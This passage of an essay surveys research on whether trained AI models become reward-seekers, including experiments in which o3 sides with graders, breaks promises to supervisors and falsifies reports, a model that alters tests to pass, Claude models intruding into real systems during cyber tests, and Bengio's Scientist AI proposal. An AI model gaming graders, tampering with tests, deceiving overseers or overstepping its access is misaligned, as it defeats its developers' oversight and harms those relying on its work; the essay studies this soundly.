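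Some evidence suggests that such equations work on real models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation to predict how behaviours will change, based on how common they are before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours them. The model's developers set the equation's one constant using a single training run. The predicted gains in each part of the reward then had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. This supports the general approach, but predicting gains in reward is easier than predicting whether a model will start to seek reward.

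The hypothesis that varied training favours reward-seeking requires that reward-seeking occur occasionally, so that training can reinforce it, and that what the model learns about pleasing one grader help with others. If every grader needed a different kind of guesswork, reward-seeking would be a collection of separate tricks.

Doing what the user wants is a general strategy, just as reward-seeking is, and accurate graders would reward both equally. If graders reward the wrong thing in 5% of tasks, an agent that always does what the user wants can earn at most 95% of the available reward, while a perfect reward-seeker can earn all of it. Adding more kinds of task would spread both strategies, but more accurate graders would reduce the reward-seeker's advantage. Developers therefore need to control grader accuracy as well as task variety.

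### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs about what each party prefers. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this procedure:

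1. They made two copies of a model and wrote thousands of synthetic documents for each, such as news articles and company memos.
2. One copy trained on documents in which the automatic grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. For the second copy, the documents reversed the two preferences.
3. Both copies did the same programming tasks, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt.
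4. The researchers compared how often each copy used each style. If both copies tended to follow the grader, the model was more sensitive to the grader than to users.

The two parties' preferences must conflict for the test to work. In early tests, the documents described only one party's preference, and models sometimes inferred that the others would agree. A model that learned what the grader liked might then have adopted that style to please the user. The documents also never showed an AI following the preferences, so the models could not copy an example.

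Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, the results changed comparatively little between versions. This makes it less likely that the shift towards the grader came merely from later versions learning better from the documents.

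Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents reversed these preferences. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

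Training that rewards cheating had a comparable effect. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks where it learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problem. On a test of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour averaged 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the one that cheated. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

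These are the best direct measurements of reward-seeking, but the rise during ordinary training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, which is crucial to whether its goals last. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, meaning the attempt the grader is about to score. It would submit the recipe that scores 90 and have no reason to obtain chips for later copies. It would seek reward again in every task, but each particular goal would end with its episode.

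A research agent like this could still do a lot of harm. If it were testing whether a new model was safe, it might produce whatever evidence the grader would accept. Several such agents could make the same mistake without coordinating, because each would be trying to satisfy the same grader.

### Whether the effect is general

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This is a useful check because other researchers can inspect the models, the documents and every result. But Højmark and colleagues had needed to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable measurements, and had warned that a null result might only mean that the method had failed. The Olmo result shows that the effect is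 not easy to reproduce, but leaves open whether o3 was unusual or the method worked less well on Olmo.

Another experiment suggests that models may confine such behaviour to tasks that look graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated readily on benchmarks. But on tests that did not involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment.

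The blogger Nostalgebraist offers a possible explanation that distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex, such as a clickbait writing style, needs no planning and carries over from training to everyday use, whereas a model follows a multi-step plan to cheat a test only when there is a test to cheat. If so, ordinary users would see irritating habits but few elaborate deceptions. Nostalgebraist reports this pattern from daily work with two models known for cheating on benchmarks.

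This is less reassuring for automated research than for chat. Much AI research consists of raising a measured score, often in a workspace that also contains the scoring program. An agent that cheats only when its work looks graded might therefore cheat often in research while behaving well with the public.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after discounting evidence that the systems were real. The models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and did not try to conceal their actions in the four cases studied. This is evidence that they pursued those tasks strongly, but it does not show that they had goals beyond the tests.

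### Measuring how hard models try

Other researchers have studied how strongly models pursue even the goals that people give them. Success alone is a poor measure of this, because an agent might fail through lack of ability or lack of effort. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how well models did on the separate parts of a task, used the results to estimate how well they could do on the whole task, and compared that estimate with how well they actually did.

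Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. A model might, for example, be able to get an accurate measurement by repeating it several times, but measure only once. If random choices would score 20 on a task, and a model's results on the task's parts suggest that it could score 80, then a score of 50 means it has achieved half of the improvement that its abilities made possible.

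Everitt and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they measured only how hard a model tries to achieve a goal it has been assigned. A model could try as hard as possible on every task and have no goals between tasks, and a model with a hidden goal could score badly because it was holding back. A low score is therefore evidence against the view that AI relentlessly pursues any goal it is given, but it provides little evidence about goals the model was not assigned.

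*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The researchers changed an agent's environment in ways that should not have affected a capable agent with a firm goal. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but irrelevant features that resembled a goal could distract it. The researchers also used probes, simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to see whether goal-related information was present before and after the model reasoned. Such information could help researchers find an aim that behaviour does not reveal, though a model can represent a goal without pursuing it.

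An agent can also lose its assigned goal during a task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents one objective and then pressured them towards others. All the agents drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept almost entirely to its objective for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. An agent that cannot keep to a goal through one long task is unlikely to pursue it across many, but this limitation was already small in the best agent of that time.

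### Whether longer tasks make errors less coherent

An AI that fails because it has the wrong goal should err in a consistent direction, while one that fails because it gets confused should make scattered errors. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided error in the standard way into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They measured incoherence as the share of error due to variance.

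Suppose the right answer is 100. One model always answers 110. Another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0, while the second's is all variance, so its incoherence is 1. Averaging many attempts would correct the second model's error but not the first's.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, in every task and leading model they tested. The effect of model size was inconsistent, so they concluded that making models larger was unlikely to eliminate incoherence by itself. If this pattern holds for research agents, a failed month-long project will more often look like a series of unrelated mistakes than like the steady pursuit of a secret aim.

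The measure is limited because incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a better model cuts bias from 50 to 2 and variance from 50 to 8. Its total error falls from 100 to 10 and its behaviour becomes much more consistent in absolute terms, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

Varied results can also hide a consistent aim. An agent that wanted a higher score might alter the test in one attempt, copy an answer in the next and flatter a human grader in a third. A researcher would then find a lot of variance in its methods but very little in whose approval it sought. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, since the late version of o3 shifted strongly towards the grader although individual attempts still differed.

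The findings on incoherence therefore weaken the argument that long tasks automatically produce a stable goal, but they do not rule out a stable tendency that training rewarded in thousands of environments. Research agents also get better at long tasks partly by noticing and correcting their own mistakes, which should reduce variance.

None of these experiments tested agents on real research projects that lasted for weeks. A convincing test would give the same agents a series of unrelated projects, vary whether they kept their notes, and include opportunities to gain something for later that would set back the current project. The opportunities would also have to look natural. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a question about graders as a test and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted.

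### Scientist AI

Developers could also avoid the problem by building AI that does not act. In a February 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and predict events without trying to change them. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data. The other would answer questions by combining the predictions of those theories, giving more weight to the likelier theories.

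Combining theories matters most when a mistake could be serious. Suppose an experiment has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under one theory, which is 90% likely to be true, and a 40% chance under another, which is 10% likely. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. Scientist AI would weight both theories and estimate it at 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4%, which might be enough to stop the experiment.

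Training would reward accurate probabilities, whatever people later did with the answers. This is similar to Drexler's proposal to score advice as if the client were certain to take it, because both remove the incentive to manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues also wanted the system to treat a sentence in its training data as something a person wrote, which might be false. A model that imitates people can imitate their goals and deceptions. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote the sentence.

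Such a system could still help to choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and they predict opposite results for experiment A but the same result for experiment B. Only A would settle which theory is right. Scientist AI could make this calculation for thousands of possible experiments and leave people to decide which to run. Like the rule of always testing the middle of a range, this method can identify useful experiments without having any goal beyond answering the question.

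Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in initial funding. It planned to start with open-source models, demonstrate that the method worked, and then persuade governments or companies to pay for a much larger version. One early use would be as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. Bengio thought the guardrail would have to be at least as intelligent as the agent it was checking, so a small demonstration would not protect a leading AI company.

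An obvious objection is that someone could easily turn the predictor into an agent. A short program could list twenty possible actions, use the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out and repeat. This program, called a scaffold, would choose and act, using the trained model only to answer questions. Developers first turned chat models into agents this way. The finished system could pursue its goal for months.

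Bengio and colleagues accept that people could misuse the system in this way, and that technical design would have to be combined with rules about who may use it and how. They reply that the goal would at least come from a person rather than being an unknown by-product of training. It would be written in the program, where others could read, change or delete it. The same predictor could also estimate the harm from each action before the program carried it out.

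This is a good reply to the worry about unassigned goals if training produces an honest predictor. A system that learned instead to predict what its graders would accept could give misleading answers about harm too. It is a weaker reply to the worry about agents in general, because a program that searches for the most effective action will also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in a thousand, a program that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that it can carry out.

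Companies would also still have Gwern's reasons for preferring agents to tools, and they would face the same pressure to remove slow human approvals. Scientist AI would let a company speed up research without training a model to pursue outcomes, but the company would have to accept a delay whenever a person had to decide what to do with an answer.
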